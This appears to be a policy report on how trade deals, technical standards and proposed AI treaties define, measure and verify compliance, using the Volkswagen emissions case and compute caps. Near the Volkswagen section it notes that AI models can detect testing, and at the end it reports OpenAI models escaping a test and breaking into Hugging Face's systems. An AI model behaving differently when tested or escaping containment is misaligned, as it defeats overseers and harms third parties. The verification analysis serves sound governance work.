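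In December 2022, WTO panels applied the same approach and ruled against the United States. In 2018 it had put tariffs of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminium, arguing that cheap imports threatened the industries its armed forces depend on. The panels found that a worldwide surplus of steel was not an emergency in international relations. The United States replied that the WTO had no authority over its security, kept the tariffs and appealed to the appeals body, which had no members to hear the case.

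If each government decides for itself whether the exception applies, it can use it to excuse any tariff. If judges decide, they will sometimes have to tell a powerful state that it is wrong about its own safety, and the state will probably ignore them. Washington gave the same answer when China complained to the WTO in December 2022 about American restrictions on exports of advanced chips. This problem would be central to an AI agreement with an exemption for "national security", because governments regard the most capable models as security assets.

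### Seventy-five percent of a car

The 2020 trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada lets a car cross their borders without tariffs if at least 75 percent of its value comes from the region. Seven "core parts", such as the engine and transmission, must also reach 75 percent. Manufacturers may use lenient methods for the core-parts test, such as treating all seven as a single part.

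The three governments disagreed about how to combine the two tests. Once the core parts have passed, Mexico and Canada count those parts' full value as regional when they calculate the figure for the whole car, while the United States counts only the portion that came from the region. The difference can decide whether a car qualifies. In this invented example, the car costs $20,000 to make.

| | Cost | Regional portion | Mexico and Canada count | United States counts |
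|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core parts | $10,000 | $8,000 | $10,000 | $8,000 |
| Everything else | $10,000 | $6,500 | $6,500 | $6,500 |
| Whole car | $20,000 | $14,500 | $16,500 (82.5%) | $14,500 (72.5%) |

Nobody disputed the threshold or the costs. Mexico and Canada asked for a panel in January 2022, and in December it ruled in their favour. The agreement provides no appeal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USMCA*, but the United States did not change its method. Fortnam reported in *USTR sticks to USMCA auto rules interpretation despite panel verdict* (2024) that American officials thought compliance would raise the foreign content of cars by up to 20 percent. Opportimes reported that in June 2026 American officials still maintained that the text did not support Mexico and Canada.

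The American reading arguably fits the purpose of the rule better, since a car with 72.5 percent regional content does not meet a 75 percent requirement in any ordinary sense. But the negotiators could have avoided the dispute by attaching a worked example like the one above. START's negotiators similarly wrote out the arithmetic for counting warheads on new missiles.

### Two hundred billion dollars of purchases

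In January 2020 the United States and China signed the "Phase One" agreement to pause their trade war. China promised to exceed its 2017 purchases of American goods and services by $76.7 billion in 2020 and $123.3 billion in 2021, or $200 billion altogether. A dollar target seems about as clear as a term can be, and the agreement specified that both countries' official trade statistics would be used to measure the purchases.

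The economist Chad Bown (2022) calculates in *China Bought None Of The Extra $200 Billion Of US Exports* that China bought about $289 billion of the covered exports over the two years, or 57 percent of the $502.4 billion it had committed to buy. If it had repeated its 2017 purchases in both years, it would have bought about $302 billion.

The pandemic and the recession explain part of the shortfall. The targets were also implausible from the beginning, as *Unappreciated hazards of the US-China phase one deal* (Bown, 2020) warned in the week after the signing. They also depended on purchases that the Chinese government only partly controlled. It could tell state companies to buy soybeans, but it could not make tourists visit during a pandemic. A promise about a party's own actions, such as how much computation it uses, is easier to keep, and the party has fewer excuses for breaking it.

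Phase One had no neutral panel to settle disputes. A complaint went from officials to their deputy ministers and then to the two chief negotiators. If the negotiators failed to agree, the accuser could impose whatever penalty it considered proportionate. The accused could not retaliate if it believed the accuser had acted in good faith. Otherwise, it could only leave the agreement. Another clause required the two governments to consult if an unforeseeable event delayed either of them. The count was never in serious doubt, but the Biden administration, which inherited the shortfall, imposed no penalty for it. Punishing China might have ended the parts of the agreement that were working.

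The five questions show how differently these terms worked.

| Question | Tariff ceiling | Food-safety restriction | 75 percent car content | Phase One purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is covered? | Imports, by customs category | Measures to protect health | Cars traded within North America | Listed American goods and services |
| What is measured? | The duty charged | Whether the measure rests on a risk assessment | Regional share of a car's value | Dollars, from official statistics |
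| How much error is tolerated? | None | No unit, so no margin | None, but the method can move the result by ten points | None, apart from unforeseeable events |
| Who declares a breach? | A panel, whose ruling the loser can now stall | The same | A panel, without appeal | Either government, for itself |
| What follows from it? | Retaliation up to a set amount | The same | Negotiation, then retaliation | A penalty the accuser chooses, or withdrawal |

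### Soybeans and an unstated start date

Trump and Xi agreed another truce in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. The White House announced in its *Fact Sheet* (2025) that China would buy at least 12 million metric tons of soybeans "during the last two months of 2025" and at least 25 million in each of the next three years. Beijing had not confirmed the purchases when the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, published *China's Latest Soybean Purchase Agreement Falls Short of Replacing Lost U.S. Exports*.

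Fortune (2025) reported that China had bought about two-thirds of the 12 million tons by the end of December. That would have been a breach of the published term, except that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had already said the deadline was the end of February. By traders' count, China reached 12 million in January. Most of the cargoes booked by December were to be loaded between then and March, so the total also depended on whether a "purchase" meant an order or a shipment, which the White House had not specified. Both governments wanted the truce to survive, so neither made an issue of it.

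In May 2026 the two governments issued separate accounts of a further deal. RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, noted that China's commerce ministry announced mutual tariff reductions that the American fact sheet left out. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) included a Chinese promise to buy at least $17 billion a year of other farm products through 2028, with the 2026 amount "prorated". China has since said that further purchases depend on the tariff cuts, which remain unfinished. On 6 November American officials told Beijing to honour its commitments immediately, and Beijing complained about new American trade restrictions, as AsiaOne's *US urges China to meet rare earths, agriculture commitments* (2026) reported. The new US-China trade council first met a week later, but it is a forum for the two governments with no neutral member.

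China has nearly met the soybean target for 2026, but in early November its purchases of other American farm goods were heading for a seven-year low. *China Nears U.S. Soybean Target as Broader Farm Pledge Looks Doubtful* (Good, 2026) quotes Bloomberg's observation that Beijing never formally confirmed the $17 billion pledge and that nobody has specified when the period for counting purchases began. If it began with the White House announcement on 17 May, China owes about $10.7 billion for 2026. If it began in October, after the two presidents agreed in September to pursue the tariff cuts, China owes $4.25 billion. The truce expires on 10 January 2027, and the two governments have not published a figure for judging whether China has kept this promise.

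## Technical standards: conformance tests and the Volkswagen case

Washington and Beijing can go months without agreeing when a purchasing period began, but a phone cannot connect to a network that uses a different signal format. Rival companies therefore write technical standards together. For many of these, they also write a *conformance test*, a fixed procedure whose result decides whether a product complies. Engineers settle many of their disagreements while drafting the test, which leaves much less to dispute when a product fails it.

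### MUST, SHOULD and running code

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which is open to anyone, writes many of the specifications by which computers exchange data. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) defines the words these specifications use for obligations. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD allows an engineer to ignore an item for valid reasons in particular circumstances, after understanding and weighing the consequences. Unlike MUST, which creates a rule, SHOULD therefore creates a legal standard, and the engineer who builds the product judges whether the product meets it.

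Bradner told authors to use MUST only where products could not otherwise work together or where some behaviour could cause harm, such as resending lost data too often. They could not use it to impose a method they preferred. This restraint would suit an AI agreement too, since every unnecessary obligation gives a rival another reason to complain.

The IETF does not vote on its specifications but relies on what David Clark, an early architect of the internet, called "rough consensus and running code" in 1992. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) gives a practical reason for not voting, which is that the organization has no formal members, so nobody could say who was entitled to vote. The chair of a working group sometimes asks people to hum for or against a proposal to gauge opinion, then decides whether the group has properly answered each technical objection. A hundred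 supporters may not be enough if five objectors have found a real fault. This gives the chair a lot of discretion, though an objector can appeal.

"Running code", meaning a working implementation, provides a check on a specification's text. *Standards Track Maturity Levels* (Housley, 2011) requires a full Internet Standard to have at least two independent implementations that work together and are in wide use. If two teams can build compatible products from the same document, they have probably read it the same way. Treaty drafters could run a similar test with little effort by giving two separate teams the same draft definition of a training run and the same computer records, then checking whether both teams reach the same total. Such a test would have exposed the disagreement over North American car parts before anyone signed.

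The IETF doesn't need to police its standards, because a product that ignores a MUST often can't communicate with other companies' products. A company that secretly exceeds a cap on training computation doesn't face this problem, and may end up with a better product.

### How a sentence becomes a pass or a fail

Mobile phone standards come from 3GPP, a partnership of standards organizations from Europe, the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and India. Engineers from Ericsson, Huawei, Qualcomm and their competitors attend the same meetings. After the United States restricted exports to Huawei in 2019, some American companies held back from standards work for fear of breaking the law. In June 2020 the Commerce Department changed its rules so they could take part alongside Huawei.

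The limit on a 4G phone's transmitting power shows how 3GPP turns a requirement into a test:

1. One group of engineers writes the requirement. On most frequencies, an ordinary phone's maximum power should be 23 dBm, or about 200 milliwatts, give or take 2 decibels.
2. Another group writes the test. A laboratory connects the phone to a machine that imitates a network and keeps ordering the phone to raise its power. After at least 200 milliseconds, the laboratory measures the average power for at least one millisecond.
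3. The same group adds an allowance for error in the measuring equipment, which is 0.7 decibels at frequencies up to 3 gigahertz. A phone therefore passes if it measures between 20.3 and 25.7 dBm.
4. Approved laboratories run the test, and an industry body certifies the phones that pass. Many network operators refuse to sell phones without a certificate.

The allowance determines in advance who benefits from measurement error. A phone that measures 25.5 dBm may be slightly too powerful, but it passes. American and Soviet officials had no such agreed line for nuclear tests, so each government decided for itself how large an estimate justified an accusation.

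Choosing the tests still requires judgment. Manufacturers, network operators and makers of test equipment help to write them, and each has commercial reasons to want some features tested and others left untested. A requirement without a test may be formally binding, but a laboratory won't notice if a phone violates it.

Patents involve even more judgment. A patent is *essential* if nobody can build a compliant product without infringing it. Owners declare their own patents essential, and the European member of 3GPP, ETSI, does not check whether they are right. When the engineers David Goodman and Robert Myers reviewed patents for 3G phones in 2005, they judged only about 21 percent of the declared families to be essential. Owners also promise to license essential patents on "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms. Courts have spent years interpreting that phrase, and companies that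 agree on how a phone should work may still need a judge to decide what they owe each other. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court upheld a ruling that Huawei must accept a worldwide licence on terms set by an English judge or stop selling the infringing products in Britain.

### Accepting another country's certificate

Common Criteria is a system for testing the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. A licensed laboratory evaluates the product, and a national agency checks the work and issues a certificate. More than 30 countries have agreed to accept these certificates from one another, so a manufacturer need not repeat the evaluation in each country. These countries also assess each other's certification agencies.

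Evaluations run from level 1 to level 7, and the higher levels require closer study of the product's design. Members used to accept each other's certificates up to level 4. Since a revision in 2014, they have generally accepted them only up to level 2, or up to level 4 if the product follows a jointly written profile that specifies what to test. A smaller group of European states has accepted certificates for smart cards up to level 7. Any member can also refuse a certificate on grounds of national security. China and Russia use versions of the same criteria at home, but they do not belong to the arrangement or accept its members' certificates.

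A certificate also depends on what the manufacturer chose to claim. The manufacturer writes a *security target* describing the product's protections and the threats they should withstand, and the laboratory checks the product against it. In 2002 Microsoft's Windows 2000 earned a level 4 certificate under a profile that assumed well-managed users with no hostile intent. The certificate was accurate, but buyers could learn little from it about how Windows would fare against determined attackers on the internet.

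### The car that recognized its test

The United States limited diesel cars to 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile (about 0.043 grams per kilometre). These gases irritate the lungs and help form smog. Laboratories tested each car on rollers, driving it through a published schedule of speeds while instruments analysed the exhaust. Because the limit was a number and the test was fixed, the rule seemed to leave no room for judgment.

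In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid engineers at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on American roads. European diesels were known to pollute more on the road than in the laboratory, and the council expected the American versions, which had to meet a stricter limit, to show that cleaner diesels were possible. The engineers fitted portable instruments to the cars and drove one, a Volkswagen Passat, about 4,000 kilometres along the west coast.

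| Car | Laboratory result | Nitrogen oxides on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | Within the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | Within the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | Within the limit | Generally at or below the limit, except on some hilly routes |

The engineers published these results in May 2014 without accusing Volkswagen of cheating. The company blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and recalled about 500,000 cars for a software update. When Californian officials tested updated cars in 2015, the emissions were still too high. American regulators then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models, and the company admitted cheating on 3 September 2015.

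Volkswagen installed software in about 11 million cars worldwide to monitor the steering wheel, speed, running time and air pressure. In an emissions test, a car runs on rollers at published speeds and nobody turns the wheel. When the readings matched a test, the software switched the pollution controls fully on, and on the road it turned them down. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty to American criminal charges and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties.

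The laboratory measurements were correct, but the cars could detect the test conditions, and some AI models can likewise detect when they are being tested. The deception came to light because anyone can obtain a Volkswagen and drive it where the company does not expect. Outsiders cannot do that with an AI model that a company uses only internally. Regulators could also withhold approval until Volkswagen explained itself, whereas nobody had that power over the Soviet Union, which defended the Krasnoyarsk radar for six years.

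Banning such software reintroduced a legal standard that takes judgment to apply. European law forbids *defeat devices*, which weaken pollution controls in normal use, except when they are needed to protect the engine from damage. Several manufacturers used this exception to defend software that reduced pollution control in cool weather. In one case before the EU's Court of Justice, the controls worked fully only between 15 and 33 degrees Celsius. The court ruled in 2022 that such a device was unlawful if it would have to operate for most of the year under normal European conditions.

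### Taking the test outdoors

Europe had been preparing on-road tests before the scandal, and required them for new models from September 2017. Testers attach portable instruments to the car and drive for 90 to 120 minutes through towns, countryside and motorways. Traffic and weather vary from one drive to the next, so software cannot match the journey to a known schedule. But the regulations count only certain temperatures, altitudes and driving styles, and a manufacturer could design a car to be clean only within those limits.

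Portable instruments are less accurate than laboratory ones, so the road limit is the laboratory limit multiplied by a *conformity factor*. The laboratory limit for diesel cars is 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre.

| New models from | Conformity factor | Road limit (mg/km) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 |
| January 2020 | 1.43 | 114 |
| September 2023 | 1.1 | 88 |

The original factor of 2.1 covered more than instrument error. Governments agreed on it in October 2015, a month after the scandal broke, partly to give manufacturers time to redesign their cars. Paris, Brussels and Madrid sued, arguing that the European Commission had weakened a limit that only legislators could change. A lower court agreed in 2018, but the Court of Justice overturned its ruling in 2022 because the cities had no right to bring the case. A tolerance that looks like a technical correction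 can therefore contain a political concession. The parties to an AI agreement could avoid some suspicion of this by publishing the measurement error and any transitional allowance as separate numbers.

### Europe's late AI standards

The European Union's 2024 AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring and law enforcement. Many of these requirements are legal standards, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Providers can instead follow *harmonised standards*, technical standards written at the European Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal cites such a standard, regulators presume that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers.

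An international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, already existed when the law passed. Published in December 2023, it sets out how an organization should manage its AI work, including its policies, responsibilities and reviews. Auditors certify the organization's management process, not the behaviour of any model, so two certified companies could release models that differ greatly in how dangerous they are. Smith notes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the EU's AI Office found ISO/IEC 42001 not fully aligned with the Act, so it is not among the harmonised standards.

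In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for a dedicated set of standards. Their joint committee, JTC 21, missed its April 2025 deadline and a second one that August, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Smith, who chairs an industry consortium on AI quality, described heated disputes among the hundreds of experts involved over working methods and participation. In October 2025 the two bodies adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) called an "exceptional package of measures". The measures allowed drafts that passed a public enquiry to skip the final formal vote.

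Legislators then postponed the deadlines in the law itself. European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites the late standards as one reason for its changes. The high-risk rules now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into certain products covered by their own EU safety laws.

One harmonised standard is ready, and the others are still in development. EN 18286, on the provider's quality management system, was cited in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The Commission has not requested any standards for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and points their developers to a voluntary code of practice that carries no presumption of compliance. Here too, the people who write the standards exercise much of the judgment. On 27 November, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development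 of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog on maladministration, wanted more openness in how the standards bodies work.

EN 18286 resembles ISO/IEC 42001 and mostly concerns the provider's organization. CEN-CENELEC's October draft, *prEN 18286* (2025), required providers to document procedures, assign responsibilities and employ competent staff. Providers would set their own quality objectives, which had to be "verifiable". An auditor can easily check that a procedure exists, but has to judge whether it works.

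The five questions show how much more judgment this leaves than a phone test does.

| Question | Phone power | Common Criteria | European road test | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is covered? | Phones of one power class | Products, within the maker's chosen security target | New cars | Providers of high-risk AI |
| What is measured? | Transmitting power | Whether the product meets its target | Nitrogen oxides per kilometre | Whether procedures exist and work |
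| How much error is tolerated? | 0.7 decibels beyond the stated range | No general margin | 10 percent | No unit, so no margin |
| Who declares a breach? | An approved laboratory | A national agency | A national authority | Often the provider first, then national authorities |
| What follows from it? | No certificate | No certificate | No approval, or a recall | Loss of the presumption, and fines if the provider also broke the law |

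### What an AI test could decide

*Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (European Commission, 2025) covers ten areas and calls for "objectively verifiable criteria", but only "where applicable". Most of the areas contain something that a laboratory or an auditor could grade pass or fail.

| Area | A test could decide | Someone would still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
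| Logging | Whether the system records every event in a scripted session | Which events are worth recording |
| Accuracy | Whether its score on fixed cases reaches a stated figure | Which cases and figure suit its use |
| Robustness | How far the score falls when testers add specified errors | Whether real errors will be similar |
| Cybersecurity | Whether listed attacks succeed | Whether attackers will find others |
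| Human oversight | Whether a stop button works within a set time | Whether an operator would know when to press it |
| Transparency | Whether the instructions contain every required item | Whether a user would understand them |
| Data | Whether each dataset has a recorded source | Whether the data represent the people affected |
| Risk and quality management | Whether a plan exists and names someone responsible | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |

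Logging is probably the easiest requirement to test completely. JTC 21 has a draft standard on it, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). Accuracy is less straightforward because the Commission's request lets providers select and declare their own metrics and levels, so a provider could pass by promising little, as with a Common Criteria security target.

A fixed accuracy test would also need a margin for chance. Suppose a provider declares that its system sorts 90 percent of job applications correctly, and a laboratory tests it on 1,000 new ones. If the claim is exactly true, the system will score below 90 percent about half the time. With a pass mark of 88 percent, that system would fail about 2 percent of the time, while one that is really 86 percent accurate would pass about 4 percent of the time. The laboratory would have to keep the test applications secret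 and replace them regularly, because a provider that obtained them could train its system to pass.

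## Limits on training computation

A provider may be able to train its system to pass a leaked test, but it cannot change the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Lawmakers in Europe and California use that number to identify the most powerful models, and some treaty drafters would use it to ban them.

### Thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) to train it. Developers may exceed this threshold, but they must notify the European Commission within two weeks and then test the model, reduce its risks, guard it against theft and report serious incidents.

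The developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the amount of computation used to train it. The Commission decides whether to accept that argument, and it can also impose the same duties on a model below the threshold if it judges the model powerful enough. The threshold settles most cases with little effort, and officials decide the unusual ones. This works because the Commission has authority over companies that sell in Europe, but no official has authority over both the United States and China.

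Even the count is approximate, since the Commission's July 2025 guidelines allow a developer's estimate to be off by up to 30 percent. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP may have used about 1.2 × 10^25.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, set its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. The total includes the original training and any later training by the developer. A developer above the threshold must publish a report when it releases the model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. If its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

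Both thresholds trigger duties but do not prohibit anything. If lawmakers set such a threshold too low, some harmless developers have to do unnecessary paperwork. A badly set threshold in a ban does more harm, because it either stops useful work or permits the model that the parties feared.

### A draft treaty with a ban

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a ban. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organization that expects superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. Their draft agreement starts with the United States and China and sets four levels:

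- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without oversight.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer must report the run in advance and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors.
- Above 10^24, nobody may train a model.
- Above 10^23, nobody may carry out *post-training*, which is further training of an existing model.

Developers had already passed the third level when the draft appeared. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train its V3 model. Scher and colleagues set the ban's threshold low on purpose, because nobody knows how much computation it takes to train a dangerous model and they expect developers to get more capability from each operation over time.

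Several clauses are meant to prevent disputes. Chips can perform 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as the more precise 16-bit arithmetic, so a developer might claim that two 8-bit operations count as one and halve its total. The draft counts either the 16-bit equivalent or the raw number of operations, whichever is higher. It also treats anyone who trains above the limits without permission as trying to build superintelligence, so an accuser need not prove intent. The Soviet Union argued about the purpose of its Krasnoyarsk radar, but a developer caught above 10^24 operations could not defend its training run that way.

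Because a computing operation leaves no trace that outsiders can see, the draft also limits chips. It measures computing power in H100s, Nvidia chips that can each perform about 10^15 16-bit operations a second. Any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility that both governments can monitor. Chips in the same building count as a group even if they aren't connected. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit affects few private individuals.

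The time a group of chips needs to reach a limit is

time = limit ÷ (number of chips × operations per second).

Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles an H100's speed, and chips that achieve half their top speed, which brings the figure back to about 10^15 operations a second. Sixteen chips then perform about 1.6 × 10^16. The last column below shows how easily they think governments could find a group of chips of each size.

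| H100 chips | Time to 10^22 | Time to 10^23 | Time to 10^24 | Could governments find them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 73 days | 2 years | With difficulty |
| 100 | 28 hours | 12 days | 4 months | With difficulty |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 3 hours | 28 hours | Probably |

Training a forbidden model on 16 unmonitored chips would take two years, which is slow enough to discourage most people. The limit on post-training is weaker, because the same 16 chips could reach 10^23 in 73 days by starting from a powerful model that anyone can already download. The draft's definition of a training run also does not specify whether successive runs on one model add up, so a developer could post-train a model five times at 9 × 10^22 and claim that no run had exceeded the limit. California's lawmakers avoided this problem by counting all the training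 together.

The draft relies heavily on judgment for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations. Either government's inspector may refuse a run or demand changes, and the agreement's technical staff may pause a run that shows "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The staff may also exempt work they consider safe, such as self-driving cars or medical technology, even above 10^24 operations.

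### Checking what a rival declares

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give inspectors two tasks, which are to confirm that developers accurately described each declared use of AI chips, and that nobody used chips without declaring it, in known or hidden data centres.

For declared training, a check could work like this:

1. The developer records the code and data it used, and saves snapshots of the model at regular intervals.
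2. Inspectors choose some of the intervals at random and repeat that part of the training on a small set of chips that both sides have secured.
3. They compare their result with the developer's next snapshot.
4. They add up the computation in all the declared work and compare it with the total that the data centre performed, which they estimate from measurements such as electricity use.

Repeating all the training would take as much computation as the original, so inspectors have to sample, as nuclear inspectors do with cans of plutonium. If a developer falsified a fraction f of the intervals and inspectors repeat k of them, their chance of finding at least one false interval is

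1 − (1 − f)^k.

Inspectors who repeat 22 randomly chosen segments of a training run have a 90 percent chance of catching a developer that falsified a tenth of its record. They need to repeat about 230 segments to have the same chance of catching one that falsified a hundredth.

Inspectors who rerun a developer's training would rarely get exactly the same numbers, because chips working in parallel may add figures in a different order, which changes the rounding. The parties would have to agree how large a difference to ignore, as phone engineers do for their test equipment. A dishonest developer might also use code or data that looks innocent and still gives matching results when inspectors rerun the training. Baker and colleagues list testing for such code and data as an unsolved problem.

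A more serious weakness of adding up the totals is that, in a large modern data centre, even a small percentage error could hide large training runs. At the speed assumed above, 100,000 H100s perform about 2.6 × 10^26 operations in 30 days. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a separate proposal for AI companies, argues that auditors could hold the error in a company's accounts to about 6 percent even if the company tried to cheat. Six percent of that total is about 1.5 × 10^25 operations, enough to hide 15 training runs at the draft treaty's limit. To rule out a single run of 10^24 operations from the totals alone, inspectors would need an error below 0.4 percent.

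Inspectors therefore need some way to check what kind of work the chips in a big data centre are doing. One option is to limit the speed of the cables between the chips. With the methods of 2025, chips that train a model together must exchange far more data than chips that only run a finished model for users. Slow cables would prevent training but still let the chips run finished models, and an inspector could check the cables without seeing anyone's code. A new training method that needs less communication would make this limit ineffective.

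The parties can decide beforehand what happens when the evidence is ambiguous. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could make refusal to cooperate a violation in itself, so that a developer gains nothing by obstructing inspectors. The MIRI draft requires the owner to switch off any chips whose use the agreement's technical staff cannot verify with enough confidence. The staff still have to judge how much confidence is enough, but they do not have to accuse anyone of cheating, and the owner can switch the chips back on once the doubt is settled. START's negotiators did something similar when they gave every disputed missile a provisional number.

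### Six layers, half of them unbuilt

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification for an agreement. Each could in principle work alone, so a cheating party would have to defeat all six.

| Layer | How it would work | State of the technology |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps protected records of what it ran | Simple versions are common, but a state could probably defeat them |
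| Network taps | A device that both sides have examined copies the data passing between chips, for comparison with declared work | Engineers still have to find or design suitable taps, and software to analyse the data |
| Power meters and other sensors | Measurements show how hard the chips worked, and trusted chips repeat parts of the work | Engineers still have to model what each kind of work should consume and build tamper-proof enclosures |
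| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations in private | Ready to use |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Ready to use |
| National intelligence | Each government spies on the other | Already in use |

The layers that rely on people are available now, but nobody knows how well they would work. Their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the three technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to gather raw evidence of a group of chips' activity without relying on a processor that both sides trust. The proposal does not cover undeclared chips.

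*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that most of the techniques best suited to a treaty are speculative or need further research, while those that governments could deploy today are of limited use for one. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chip features able to withstand a capable state would take two to five years to develop, and they saw no significant progress in the year or so after that estimate appeared. Until such features exist, their draft agreement relies on inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips.

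Such access creates a sharp trade-off between transparency and security. The draft would have developers show inspectors all their training code and data, but inspectors could not take storage devices away. For sensitive sites such as military data centres, which a suspicious rival would most want to enter, it suggests more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors.

### Chips nobody declared

Baker and colleagues limit their study to work that uses thousands of chips for months. The MIRI draft's limits are far smaller, which makes hidden chips a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, sort the measures in eight proposed AI agreements by the problem each would solve (a GPU is the most common type of AI chip). They identify three problems:

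- preventing chips in monitored facilities from doing forbidden work
- preventing newly made chips from going anywhere else
- finding existing chips that nobody declared.

They then ask whether each solution would still work if developers learned to train dangerous models with fewer chips. Monitored facilities remain manageable, because inspectors can have a facility's power cut if they doubt it. New chips also remain manageable, because few companies can make them and governments could halt production in the worst case. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the special memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits.

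Finding hidden chips is the first part of verification to fail. Satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The MIRI draft covers groups of chips more than 600 times smaller than this, which would fit in an ordinary office. Satellites also can't reliably find a group of a thousand chips, which could do enough training computation in 12 days to break the draft's ban.

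Records are more useful than satellites for tracing chips. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million most advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China without naming an owner. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or to owners it could not identify. Governments with access to customs files and sales records could trace more chips than Epoch can, but a state that wanted to hide chips would control many of those files. Koopmanschap and Barten found that existing proposals focus more on monitoring declared chips than on finding hidden ones.

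As in Iraq, certifying every declared site would not remove this doubt. The MIRI draft therefore provides for *challenge inspections*, short-notice visits to places where a party suspects a violation.

### A cap that loosens every year

A limit of 10^24 operations would allow more capable models each year as training methods became more efficient, even if inspectors could count every operation perfectly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates the efficiency gain at about sixfold a year. Epoch AI produces such estimates by combining the trend in models' abilities with data on the computation used to train them, and statistically separating the improvement due to more computation from that due to better software.

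After two years at that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would accomplish what takes 3.6 × 10^25 today, so the cap would be 36 times looser although nobody had changed or broken it. The parties could prevent this with a schedule that divided the cap by six each year. But the cap would then reach 10^22 in about two years and seven months, the level below which the draft allows unsupervised training. The limit on chips would also have to fall, because within about 19 months a single H100 could do the work of today's 16.

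Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of threefold a year. At that rate, the cap would be nine times looser after two years, and one chip could do the work of 16 after about two and a half. They warn that ordinary home computers would eventually be powerful enough to matter, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

The rate for small training runs may be lower than either estimate. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large runs much more than small ones. In his hypothetical example, a design that makes training four times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP makes it only 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP. Estimates based on the largest models could therefore overstate how fast a low cap loosens. Negotiators would need measurements near 10^24 FLOP to know by how much.

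Lowering a cap also affects more people who pose no danger. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports the researcher Puri's argument that models well below existing thresholds can be dangerous, and that lowering the thresholds enough to cover them would disrupt many harmless academic and business projects.

### Frontier models under the line

In December 2026, a disclosure by Anthropic's chief science officer provided evidence that the existing thresholds are out of date. Most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). That total includes reinforcement learning and other later training. Outsiders had generally guessed higher.

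Some of the most capable models in the world are therefore below California's 10^26 threshold. A company that has trained even one model above the threshold keeps some of its duties under SB 53, but it must report on a new model only if that model is also above the threshold. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave the example of an incident earlier in 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He noted that reliance on the threshold had left this incident outside the law.

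Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June 2026. McCandlish expects that change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believes its training is more efficient than theirs. After the break-in, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). On 18 November the state published its next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

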